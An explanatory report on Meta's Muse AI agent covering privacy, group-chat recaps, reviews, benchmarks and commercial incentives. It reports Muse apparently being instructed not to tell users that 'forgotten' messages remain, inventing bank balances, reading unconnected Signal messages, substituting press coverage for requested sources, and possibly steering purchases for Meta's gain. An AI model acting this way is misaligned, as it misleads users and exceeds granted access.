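| Other users' agents | No | A separate virtual computer for each user |
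| Meta's advertising systems | No | Meta's promise |
| Training of Meta's AI models | Yes, unless the user opts out | A setting the user has to change |
| Meta's staff | Not allowed, but technically possible | Company policy |

### Other users, advertising, training and staff

Meta calls each user's virtual computer a Secure VM. It holds the user's data and the logins for connected services, and Meta says nobody else's agent can reach it. Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice president, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta divides each VM into two parts. Muse works in one part with the user's files, while the other contains more sensitive data and the programs that check what Muse does, so a problem in the first part shouldn't automatically expose the second.

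Sheasha writes that Muse still sends "limited data" out of the Secure VM for inference (running the language model to produce a reply) and telemetry (reports on how the software is working). If a user asks Muse to explain a friend's message, the text of that message probably leaves the Secure VM so that the model can process it.

Outside researchers found security flaws in Muse before its release, according to Sheasha. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that, just before launch, Meta fixed one that could have exposed sensitive internal databases. Meta now pays up to $300,000 for reports of new flaws.

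Meta promises that Muse doesn't share a person's conversations, or the data in their VM, with its ad systems. This should cover a question about hotels in Lisbon and Muse's answer. But if the same person has saved a reel about Lisbon, Instagram has its own record of that, which Meta can use without any data from Muse. If an advertisement for a Lisbon hotel then appears, the user can't tell whether it was prompted by the conversation or the saved reel, or was a coincidence. A shop where Muse buys shoes might also report the sale to Meta, as many advertisers do to measure whether their advertisements work.

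Meta uses people's interactions with Muse for training unless they opt out. Disconnecting a service does not opt them out. For example, a user who disconnects their email stops Muse from reading new messages, but Meta can still use what they type to Muse for training.

Meta can also learn from users through the lessons Muse agents share. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which analyzes instructions found in Muse's own files, quotes a line about agents on many virtual machines that "teach each other through shared lessons". A lesson might cover when a reminder is most likely to persuade someone. Meta told Time that it removes identifying details and uses the lessons to improve the product as a whole, without passing them directly from one user's machine to another's.

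A lesson such as "short reminders work better after 10 PM" could not identify a user, but one about somebody whose sister runs the only bakery on a small island could still identify that person after the name is removed. Meta instructs the agents to remove identifying details themselves, so the protection depends on how well Muse judges what could identify a person. It is also unclear whether opting out of training stops the lessons, since a company can improve a product without training a model.

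David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, said at launch that policy bars the company from accessing users' Muse data, but he acknowledged that access would still be technically possible. Meta advertises a future version of Muse that "not even Meta" can access, which suggests that the company can access the current one.

A policy against reading people's data is worth having. Most companies that store email rely on one, and an employee who breaks it can lose their job. But Meta can change its policy, and a court may be able to order a company to hand over data it can read. The word "agent" can also mislead. People who act as agents for others, such as lawyers, often have a legal duty to protect their clients' interests. In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, Calli Schroeder warns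 against assuming that an AI agent has any such duty.

### Making Muse forget something

Users can tell Muse in the chat to forget something, for example by writing "forget that I'm looking for a new job".

Time reports that asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user mentioned it, and that Meta instructs Muse not to point this out. A fairly innocent explanation is that users can scroll up and see the message. But someone who asks an assistant to forget a secret, and is told that it has, probably won't check whether the message is still there. Meta could easily add a one-line reminder that it is.

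Muse keeps its notes in text files, so users can check more thoroughly by opening these files in a file browser or exporting them. The job-seeker could search them for the name of the company she applied to. Few people will do this, and Time doubts that most users know the files exist.

Removing a fact from the notes also leaves its source in place. Suppose Muse learned about the job search from an emailed interview invitation. According to Time, Muse updates its notes every hour and reviews the day's conversations every night, so it could find the email again and write the same note. Meta doesn't say in its launch text whether "forget" prevents this. The safest option is to also delete the email or disconnect the account that contains it.

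Deleting a Muse chat in Instagram may also leave the copy in the Muse app, but neither Meta's September text nor Faisal says whether it does. Any lesson Muse has already passed to Meta would be even harder to withdraw, because Meta would have to find one person's contribution after removing the details that linked it to them.

### Confidential VM

Meta plans to block its own access to users' data with Muse Confidential VM. This would encrypt the whole virtual computer, including the user's data and conversations with Muse, with a key that only the user holds.

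This is harder for an agent than for stored files. A company can store an encrypted photo without opening it, but Muse has to read an email to answer it, often while the user is asleep, so the text has to exist somewhere in readable form at that moment. Confidential VM is meant to solve this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer's hardware. According to Meta's white paper on Private Processing, a related system for WhatsApp, unauthorised parties, including Meta, can't view the data in a TEE even while a program is using it.

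Users can't inspect Meta's data centres, so they need another reason to believe this. Meta plans to let selected security firms audit the source code, and to publish the finished programs along with a public log. People could then check that the machine they connect to is running the published software. Hardly any users will do this themselves, but a few competent people would be enough to notice a mismatch.

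The security company Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that compromised the system's privacy, all of which Meta has patched. The auditors concluded that TEEs "aren't a silver bullet". This is a reason to wait for an audit of Confidential VM before relying on it, though it is mildly encouraging that Meta commissioned the earlier audit and fixed the flaws it found.

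Confidential VM doesn't seem to have been released. In September Meta promised it for "later this year", and on 6 October Time reported that it was not yet available. By early December there was still no report of a release. People using Muse now therefore probably have the ordinary Secure VM, whose contents Meta could technically read.

Once it launches, Confidential VM will protect only the data that stays inside it. If Muse emails a hotel about a user's food allergy, the hotel will have that email. Conversations in Instagram may also fall outside this protection, because Instagram handles the messages too.

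### Which rules cover a chat inside Instagram

Instagram's direct messages are not end-to-end encrypted. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages, and the company that carries them can't. Instagram used to offer this as an option, but *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) reported in March that Meta would withdraw it, and *Instagram Drops Encrypted DMs* (Truță, 2026) confirms that users have been unable to send such messages since 8 May.

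According to Meta, few people had turned on encryption, so Instagram could already read most users' messages before May. Those who had turned it on presumably include many of the people who most needed it. *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety*, written for people who support survivors of domestic violence, explains that Instagram can now access the contents of all direct messages. This does not mean that Instagram watches them live.

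City AM's *Meta can read your Instagram DMs from today* reports that the NSPCC, a British child protection charity, welcomed the change because abuse can go unseen in encrypted chats, while privacy groups accused Meta of giving in to pressure from regulators.

Meta took the opposite approach on WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption is the default. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026) contrasts Instagram with WhatsApp, for which Meta has built Private Processing so that its AI can work on messages without Meta being able to read them. Meta designed it for uses that include summarising messages, so it already has a way to recap a group chat on WhatsApp that doesn't depend on trusting its staff.

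Meta has made different statements about the three kinds of conversation in the Instagram inbox. According to City AM, Instagram has previously said that it doesn't use direct messages to train AI models. MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta would use conversations with the older Meta AI chatbot to personalise content and advertisements from 16 December 2025, and that users could opt out only by not using the chatbot. Meta excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea for the time being, and said it would not use sensitive topics such as health or political views to target advertisements. Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems.

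A user could easily confuse Meta AI with Muse. Someone in Toronto who asks Meta AI about running shoes may see ads for them as a result, but Meta's September promise suggests that asking Muse the same question in the next thread shouldn't lead to such ads.

Meta has not repeated that promise for the Instagram chat, and Instagram's own privacy policy makes the matter less clear. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Instagram extended the policy in December 2025 to "AI at Meta". Instagram collects what people write to these AI products, including what they write about other people, and uses it to personalise features, content and advertisements.

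Muse didn't exist as a public product then, so Meta can't have written the change with the Instagram chat in mind. But a Muse chat is an interaction with Meta's AI, and it now happens inside Instagram. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes a passage on agentic AI from Meta's privacy policy. The passage covers messages "you or others exchange with these features", a description that seems to fit Muse well.

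The September promise probably still applies. Meta made it about people's conversations with Muse, with no exception for where they take place, and a conversation held in Instagram also appears in the Muse app. A specific promise about one product should also count for more than a general policy about many.

The doubt arises because Meta says only that *Muse* doesn't share conversations with the ad systems. If Instagram keeps its own copy of a chat, Meta could use that copy for advertising and its statement about Muse would still be true. There is no evidence that Meta does this, and it would be very risky after promoting Muse on privacy. But neither the launch text nor the parts of the policy that Naidu and ConductAtlas describe rule it out.

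Meta also hasn't confirmed that opting out of training in Muse covers what a user writes to Muse in Instagram, though users would expect it to. Until Meta does, a cautious person can ask Muse about recipes in Instagram and start a new conversation in the Muse app for anything about their health or marriage, which avoids creating a copy in Instagram.

### When one person asks for a recap of a group chat

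These settings all belong to the person who uses Muse, but a recap of a group chat also involves other members who may never have opened Muse.

There is somewhat stronger evidence that Muse can read other chats than TechRadar's ambiguous phrase "latest conversations". *Meta переносить Muse безпосередньо в особисті повідомлення в Instagram* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, cites Instagram as saying that users can catch up on conversations they may have missed in their other direct messages. However, the article probably draws on TechCrunch, so it isn't independent confirmation.

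Suppose six friends are planning a birthday dinner in a group chat, and one of them, Nadia, asks Muse for a recap after her flight. In one of the 140 messages, Tom says he will come alone because he and his partner are barely speaking. No one in the group, including Tom, has agreed to let Muse read that message.

If Nadia asks Muse to recap a group chat that includes a message from Tom, she can make a good case that she has done nothing unusual. Tom sent the message to her, and she was free to read it, search the chat for his name or ask her husband to read it aloud. If she were blind, a program would read it to her, and nobody would think Tom had to approve the program first. Only Nadia receives the recap, so no other person learns anything from it. Meta already had access to Tom's words, because Instagram stores the messages in a form it can read. And if everyone in a group had to consent,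 any one of them could stop Nadia from using a tool that helps her with her own inbox.

Tom could fairly reply that Muse may keep a record of his message, whereas Nadia would skim it and perhaps forget it by the weekend. Time reports that Muse keeps pages on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The pages record how the user met them, what they have in common, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" within the social group. Tom told five friends why he was coming alone, but he didn't agree to have his relationship recorded in a file that Muse updates every hour.

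Two investigations support this. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Wired report that security researchers had extracted instructions for Muse to make pages about people. Time reviewed the instructions itself. A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute Time's findings and said Muse remembers information about others "that you choose to share" so that it can be helpful. The instructions don't prove what Muse has written in any particular account, and both reports predate Muse's Instagram chat, so it isn't certain that Muse makes such pages from Instagram group chats. But messages are among the things Time lists, so it would be surprising if Meta had made an exception for these chats without advertising it.

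The spokesperson's answer is also weaker for group chats than for ordinary conversation with Muse. Nadia chooses what to share about Tom when she types "Tom is allergic to nuts", but she can't know what she is sharing about him when she asks for a recap of 140 messages she hasn't read.

Tom can't do much about it. Nadia can opt out of training, ask Muse to forget things and read its files, but Tom has none of these options on Nadia's account, and he probably doesn't know that there is anything to forget. Deciding not to use Muse himself gives him little protection. Suppose that each Instagram user has a 10% chance of asking Muse for recaps, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of the other five people in Tom's group does so is

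1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. In a group of 20, with 19 other people, it is about 86%. Friends often take up the same apps together, which would make the figure for a typical group lower, but Tom is probably in more than one group.

Each argument seems right about a different case. Nadia's is convincing when Muse produces a recap and then discards it, because that is close to reading her own messages with help. It doesn't justify a lasting profile of Tom, because her right to read a message doesn't obviously include a right to have a company's software build a record of his life from it. So it matters most whether Muse keeps anything about the other members after answering Nadia.

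Meta could make recaps temporary by default, so that Muse saved the new date of the dinner but nothing about Tom's relationship. Nadia would still get everything she asked for. Notifying the group whenever someone requests a recap would be more open, but five friends would also learn that Nadia hadn't read their messages, which some people would consider another privacy problem. A setting that let a group keep Muse out would be more useful to a support group than to friends planning a birthday dinner.

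### The dispute over Muse Image

The July dispute over Muse Image, Meta's picture generator, was also about other people's consent. Meta launched the generator on 7 July 2026 with a feature that let users add an adult's likeness to an AI image by tagging that person's public Instagram account. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's podcast, *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, users needed only the person's username.

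Meta included public accounts in its AI image maker by default. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that account holders had to opt out if they didn't want people to use their images, and that Instagram didn't notify them when someone did. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to get people's consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members how to opt out.

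Meta first responded that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. This did not address the complaint, because someone might also object to an image those protections allow, such as a flattering picture of them at a party they never attended.

Meta withdrew the tagging feature about three days after launch. PPC Land reports that Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and was "no longer available". Meta didn't disclose how many images people had made with it, or how many accounts they had used without the owner's involvement.

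The comparison with Nadia's recap partly favours Muse, because a recap goes to one person who was entitled to read the messages, while an AI image can circulate among strangers. But Tom's message was private, and the images came from posts that people had made public. The people in the images also had a setting they could change. Meta has described no equivalent for someone who wants to stop other people's Muse agents from taking notes on them.

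The quick withdrawal shows that Meta will respond to complaints, but people could complain about Muse Image because anyone could make a picture of a celebrity and post it as an example. A page about Tom in Nadia's files produces no such public evidence, and Tom may never find out about it.

### The ICO's statement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, can ask about things that the people affected can't see. It published its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) on 24 November, the day Muse launched there.

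Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, wrote that the regulator had made Meta's legal responsibilities clear to the company before the launch, including that "users and the wider public" must be able to meaningfully understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The mention of the wider public matters for Tom because Meta's assurances are nearly all about what users can do with their own Muse, whereas the ICO expects people outside the product to have some control too. Arnold didn't explain what form this should take, and it isn't obvious how Tom could control a file on Nadia's virtual computer without learning what else is in it.

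Meta has also committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, which will let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. Meta has to comply with UK data protection law whether or not it takes part in the scheme, and Arnold wrote that Meta is responsible for making sure its products comply.

The statement is neither an approval of Muse nor a finding against it. Arnold gave no timetable for Meta's reports and didn't say whether the ICO would publish them, so the public may not learn much from the scheme unless something goes wrong. Meta had not yet brought the Instagram chat to Britain, so the ICO has a chance to ask what Muse keeps from a group recap before British users can request one.

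## How well Muse does these tasks

A recap that left out the cake would be no use to Nadia, even if it were private. Nobody outside Meta can yet say how often Muse makes that kind of mistake in Instagram. As of early December, eleven days after the launch, nobody seems to have published a hands-on test of the Instagram chat with a stated method. TechRadar's launch report comes closest, calling Muse "incredibly helpful" in the right setting, but it is describing Muse in general.

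The other evidence is less direct. Reviews of Muse outside Instagram each describe one person's experience with a few tasks, some of them similar to those the Instagram chat offers. Tests on standard problems compare Muse Spark, the underlying model, with its competitors. Usage figures show how many people try Muse and come back, which suggests whether they like it but not whether its shopping lists are right.

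### Reviews of Muse outside Instagram

The most detailed review is *First Impression of Muse*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, whose author had used Muse for about a day. *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (Radochia, 2026), published by Android Authority, describes a longer trial. The least favourable results are in The News International's *Meta's Muse AI took over real life tasks, here's where it failed* (2026), which summarises a test by another, unnamed writer.

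| What the reviewer asked for | What Muse did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The best eBay deals on vintage electronics, twice a day | Made a poor first list, then good ones after correction | Radochia |
| Emails offering products to review | Found an important one the reviewer had missed | Radochia |
| A tidier inbox and a check of card statements | Made a daily digest and spotted an unused subscription | The News International |
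| Ten direct quotes from podcasts | Had them ready the next morning | MBI Deep Dives |
| An Airbnb for eight adults | Got as far as payment, but needed an Airbnb login to finish | MBI Deep Dives |
| A winter jacket | Showed a discount that was no longer available | MBI Deep Dives |
| Deodorant from Amazon | Got as far as payment, with a slower delivery than Amazon's app offered | MBI Deep Dives |
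| A Chipotle meal through DoorDash | Went round the same login loop three times | MBI Deep Dives |
| A trampoline-park birthday party | Could not organise it | The News International |
| A school signup form | Could not get past a Google login | The News International |
| Renewal of a Girl Scouts membership | Failed when the payment page timed out | The News International |
| An annual medical check-up | Could not get past an insurance check | The News International |

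Muse was mostly good at finding and sorting things, but it often failed when a website required a login, a payment or proof of insurance. The failed medical booking was especially annoying because Muse had already collected a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. Some websites also block agents deliberately, which a better model wouldn't fix.

Many of the failures in the table wouldn't arise in the Instagram chat, because Muse doesn't have to log in to a shop to sort saved posts into folders or write an itinerary. But the mistakes Muse made before it reached a login page could easily happen in Instagram too.

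Of the tasks in these reviews, the podcast request is the most similar to a question about a reel. When the MBI Deep Dives reviewer first asked for the key points of some podcast episodes, Muse relied on web browsing and press coverage instead of the episodes. It went through the recordings only after the reviewer told it to. A similar shortcut with a recipe reel would be hard to notice. If the reel showed a chickpea curry, Muse might find a written recipe online and return a sensible list of ingredients for a different curry from the one in the reel.

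The reviewer didn't learn that the discount had ended until they asked Muse to buy the jacket. Someone using Muse only to compare prices on an item in a post would have been left with the wrong price. Muse's explanation was that it had run "a catalog search and wider web sweep", but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. The reviewer's guess is that Muse used product lists that shops upload to Meta for advertising, typically once a day, which would explain the old price.

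Muse's first list for Radochia's eBay search contained items in poor condition or of the wrong kind. In a second message, he asked for newly listed items that were new in the box or in excellent condition and available to buy immediately, and from then on Muse sent what he wanted. He estimates that the search would otherwise take him 30 minutes a night. A correction like this is well worth making for a search that runs twice a day, but someone planning a single weekend in Lisbon might spend as long correcting the plan as they would have spent making it.

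A plan can also be accurate without saving any time. For the Airbnb request, Muse filled in the dates and the number of guests, read the search results and returned what the reviewer calls a wall of text. The reviewer could accept Muse's choice without looking, but few people would do that for a family holiday. The alternative was to open every option and compare them, as people already do on Airbnb. Muse did answer quickly, while Instinct, a competing agent from a startup, took an hour to answer the same request.

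Other verdicts are more positive but less informative. AInauten's *Meta's Muse AI works and creeps me out* summarises a September test by the technology site The Verge, in which shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, though Muse gathered far more personal information than the tester expected. Tom's Guide expresses disbelief at how well Muse handled everything in the headline of *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*. TechRadar predicts that personal agents will probably change the world in the headline of *I gave Muse access to my personal data*.

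The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Muse can search and wait, which suits reminders and trip alerts, but planning a children's party requires judging which guests, dates and compromises are acceptable. Muse managed three of the nine tasks in The News International's summary: the inbox, the card statements and an unremarkable suggestion about sleep based on heart-rate data. A reviewer who tested only the inbox and card statements would have reviewed it very favorably.

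After a few days of testing, Karissa Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve". But Jonathan Bell (2026), in *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, describes a general consensus that Muse sometimes interrupts conversations and creates busywork around tasks that didn't exist before. The save prompt could have this effect on Instagram, since someone who bookmarks a video of a deep-fried watermelon because it is funny doesn't need a folder for it.

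Reviewers may also give Muse credit for work that people did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, writes that contractors had quietly placed some of the phone calls made through Muse. A reviewer who praises how Muse persuaded a restaurant to take a booking might therefore be praising a contractor's work. This shouldn't affect reviews of tasks that don't need a call, such as making a shopping list.

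Users can also run out of allowance. The MBI Deep Dives reviewer used 81% of a week's free allowance in about a day. The free plan then allowed up to 100 million tokens a week (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). Radochia, who ran recurring searches, used about 6% a day. One meal plan a week probably wouldn't use up the allowance, but planning a holiday through long browser sessions could.

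### Messages that nobody asked for

The reviewers mostly judged Muse on tasks they gave it. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters report by Paul (2026), describes things Muse did without being asked. It draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees, many from a group for reporting problems to the team that builds Muse.

Employees described messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. One man used Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing. Along with the usual update, Muse told him he had $2,722.58 in one bank and $5,899.57 in another. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and he feared the balances were somebody else's.

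Meta's spokesperson called the examples "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real.

Meta's explanation is better for privacy than the alternative, but it raises doubts about Muse's shopping lists. If it is right, Muse made up two bank balances to the cent and gave them unprompted in a chat about fishing. It could presumably also make up "400 g of red lentils" for a reel in which the cook never gives an amount. The man noticed because he knew he hadn't connected a bank account, but someone who hasn't watched the reel closely would have no similar way to spot a made-up amount.

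Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she hadn't connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters, working with staff at Signal and the research group AI Now Institute, then got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. Meta says Muse can use other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. If Muse can read notifications, it can presumably also see previews of Instagram messages, even if the user never asks for a recap.

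The posts don't give an error rate. People post in a problem group when something goes wrong, so two dozen complaints could come from a few hundred conversations or from millions. The posts do show that the errors happened to people who knew the product well. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms hold users responsible for what the agent does.

### Results for Muse Spark

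Muse can only do these tasks well if its underlying model is capable enough. When Meta released the first Muse Spark in April, the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on selected tests in Meta's own results, according to *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026). It was notably behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether an agent can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. Meta acknowledged gaps in "long-horizon agentic systems", meaning work that takes an agent many steps. Planning a week of meals from five videos is a small example of such work.

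Those results are from five months before Muse came out, and Meta has updated the model since. Axios reported in September that, according to Meta, version 1.3 was significantly better at agentic tasks, and that Wang considered it "very competitive with frontier models". The article includes no supporting scores. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all announced models or updates in the same week, so the April comparison is out of date for the competitors too.

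Newer scores would still not show whether a meal plan suits a household. A test like Terminal-Bench has to be easy to mark, so each task has a result that a program can check, such as whether a file contains the right data. Nobody can write a program to check whether five dinners suit a particular family. A plan could have every quantity right and still put a 90-minute roast on the evening when both parents get home at seven, or use fresh coriander in four dinners when one person thinks it tastes of soap. The family would quickly spot either problem, but no benchmark includes their schedule and tastes.

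Muse may also do better than the model alone if it remembers the daughter's shellfish allergy, or worse if it can't process the cook's speech in a reel. A bad score for the model would still be a warning, because a model that loses track halfway through a long job will probably also leave out an ingredient when it merges five lists.

### How many people use Muse

In *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, Ingham (2026) reported on 9 November that Muse had passed 11 million users after its release in the United States and Canada. Ingham doesn't say who counted them or define "user". The number probably comes from Meta, since outsiders can estimate downloads but can't see accounts. A "user" might be anyone who has ever opened Muse, or only someone who has sent it a message in the past month, which could be a much smaller group.

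Paul's figures are clearer. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by 18 November, and Meta had disclosed that around a quarter of the people who set up accounts came back each day. The two totals don't conflict, because people can use Muse on the web or in WhatsApp without downloading the app. If all 11 million users had set up accounts, the daily number would be

11 million × 0.25 = 2.75 million

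Paul calls this retention strong, and people don't usually return to a useless product every day. But Meta promoted Muse heavily to the more than 3.6 billion people who use its other apps, which must account for many of the downloads. Daily use also doesn't show that Muse does every task well, because someone like Radochia can open it every day for a news digest without ever asking it about a recipe, and people keep using products whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

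Ingham reports that online shopping was the most popular use, cited by a quarter of North American users. So the jacket with the wrong price came up in the kind of task people most often use Muse for.

All these figures predate the Instagram chat. Later user totals may be harder to interpret because they could include people who link an account after seeing the save prompt, let Muse make three folders and never open it again.

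### A test for the Instagram chat

An independent researcher could find out much more without Meta's help. They would start with an Instagram account that has a fixed set of 60 saved posts, perhaps 30 recipes, 15 travel reels, ten products and five jokes. Two people would first go through every post and record the facts that a plan depends on, including quantities, servings, allergens, locations and opening days. The set should contain traps, such as a curry paste with shrimp, a museum that closes on Mondays and a soup with no stated number of servings.

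The researcher would then give Muse the same requests in the same words, asking it to plan five dinners with one shopping list for a household of four, and to plan a three-day trip. Each run would need a new Muse account, because Muse might otherwise retain corrections from the previous run. The researcher would also record the date, since Meta can change the model at any time.

Several people would do the same jobs by hand, from the same posts. They would make mistakes too, so the researcher should mark their plans against the same list of facts. The researcher could also give the recipes to an ordinary chatbot, to see whether Muse does more than save the user some copying and pasting.

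The researcher should count minor errors, such as too many onions, separately from dangerous ones, such as missed allergens. To find out whether the plans suit people, the researcher could give households one plan by Muse and one by a person, without saying which is which, and ask which they would rather cook.

The time Muse saves is

minutes saved = time by hand − (time to ask + time to check + time to fix)

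Suppose the dinners and the list take 40 minutes by hand. With Muse, the user spends two minutes asking, ten checking and eight fixing, and saves 20 minutes. If the user doesn't trust the list and watches all five reels again, checking might take 25 minutes, and Muse would save only five. Radochia's 30 minutes is an estimate of only the time the work takes by hand, so he probably saves less than that.

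A fixed set of posts makes the runs comparable, but it can't show whether Muse understands why somebody saved a post, because the researcher chose the posts. To test that, volunteers would have to let Muse sort their own saved posts into Collections. The researcher could then count how many posts the volunteers moved to a different Collection.

Rare but serious errors need the most runs. If Muse missed an allergen in one plan out of ten, it would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 plans without a miss:

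0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

Thirty clean plans would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in ten, but they couldn't rule out one in 50. Ruling out one in 100 with similar confidence would take about 300 clean plans, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That is too many for a journalist with a week to write a review. Meta could easily run that many, and the result would be more convincing if somebody else chose the recipes.

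## What Meta, shops and creators stand to gain or lose

Muse can give a user a shopping list with every price correct and still send them to a shop that benefits Meta more than the user. A test that only counted errors would miss this. Meta's incentive to allow it depends on how the company earns money from Muse.

### How Meta earns money from Muse

Muse has a free plan, and at launch Meta also sold subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios. Wang told Axios that the free plan should be enough for the vast majority of users, and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Those were US prices in September and may have changed, but current prices can be checked in the app. Muse had no ads at launch, but Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

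Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that the company would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. In *Meta's Muse AI*, an analysis for the Indian magazine Open, Sunny K S writes that Zuckerberg wants to start earning from Muse sooner, through these fees and through subscriptions.

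The sums could be large. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than either company expected.

If the fee were 5%, a number chosen only for illustration, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 purchase. A free user who made two such purchases a month would bring in as much as a subscriber on the $20 plan. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. Subscriptions alone are unlikely to achieve that if Wang is right that most people will stay on the free plan.

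Meta also sells its own products through Muse. PYMNTS's *Meta Offers $299 Muse Charm Device via Muse App* (2026) reports that on 1 December Meta began selling the Muse Charm, a $299 pocket-sized AI device, in the United States, and that people can buy it only through Muse. Shoppers who ask Muse whether the Charm is worth the price are therefore getting advice from the seller's own software.

### Buying a pair of shoes from a post

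The examples in Сизов's report on the Instagram launch include finding a Black Friday discount on shoes. Suppose a user forwards a creator's post about running shoes to Muse, which finds them for $120. The user wants to buy them, either in the Instagram chat, if Meta allows purchases there, or by continuing in the Muse app.

Stripe describes two ways for Muse to pay with Link. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse can check out with the user's saved payment method. At other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Either way, the user first approves the total in the chat, and Muse never receives the real card details.

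PPC Land reports that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three checkout paths. One guess is that the third is for Shop Pay, a rival payment service that Meta said in September was coming soon.

If the shoes arrive damaged or never arrive, Link's purchase protections may cover them. Meta says the protections also cover price drops and free returns on eligible purchases. Free returns are useful when software chose the shoes, because a buyer who gets the wrong pair loses only the time it takes to send them back.

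Stripe announced the service for consumers in the United States, so someone using the Instagram chat in Japan or Mexico might get the same price comparison but have to pay another way.

The table shows who would probably gain money and information from the sale. Much of the last column is inferred from how such purchases work, because the companies haven't published a full account.

| Party | Money from the $120 | What it probably learns |
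|---|---|---|
| The shop | The price, less any fees | The buyer's name, address and order |
| Stripe | A payment fee, at least when the shop uses Stripe | The shop, the total and the payment method |
| Meta | A fee from the shop, once its October plan is in force | The post, the request, the options Muse found and the purchase |
| The creator | Nothing, unless a deal with the shop covers this sale | Nothing about the sale |

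Only Meta can follow the whole path from post to purchase, so its promise to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems matters a great deal. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* points out that this promise is a policy Meta could revoke, and that Meta earns most of its revenue from knowing what people want.

### Does Muse work for the user or for the shops?

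A conflict of interest arises when someone who is supposed to act for one person has a separate reason to prefer a different result. It doesn't require wrongdoing. An estate agent who earns more by selling a house quickly has one even if they wait for the best offer.

Meta has a conflict of interest with Muse. The agent finds products for users, and Meta sells advertising to many of the shops that make or stock those products. If Meta charges shops for sales, it will have a second conflict of interest.

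Meta can make a good case that Muse still serves the user. Shops can't buy ads in Muse, so a search for running shoes doesn't begin with sponsored pairs, as it might on a shopping website. Subscriptions give Meta some income that doesn't depend on what people buy. If every shop paid the same fee, Meta would have little reason to favor one over another selling at the same price.

Meta would also have a lot to lose. Suppose a user spends $200 a month through Muse, so that a 5% fee brings Meta $120 a year. Muse could recommend a $120 pair of shoes when an $80 pair would do, and Meta would earn $6 instead of $4. But if the user noticed and stopped shopping with Muse, Meta would lose the $120. Steering this user to the dearer pair pays only if the chance of losing them is below

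2 / 120 ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%. For an exact model that anyone can look up in ten seconds, the risk is probably higher than that, and Meta would do better to have Muse find the cheapest pair.

Users often can't notice when Muse leaves out a product. Someone who asks for "a jacket like this one" has no list of similar jackets to check against, and the request to approve the purchase shows the total for the jacket Muse chose but not what the alternatives cost. For vague requests like this, which people are likely to send with an Instagram post, the risk of losing the customer could easily fall below 1.7%.

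Even when every shop pays the same rate, a fee on sales also gives Meta a reason to have Muse recommend buying something. Meta would earn nothing when Muse advised someone to keep their old shoes or buy a used pair from a neighbour for cash. A bias towards buying is harder to detect than a preference for one shop.

Advertisers could have an advantage in Muse without anyone at Meta deciding to favour them. The MBI Deep Dives reviewer guessed that Muse had found the winter jacket in product lists that shops upload to Meta for advertising. If that is right, Muse can find shops that advertise with Meta more easily than shops that don't, even though the advertisers didn't pay specifically for this.

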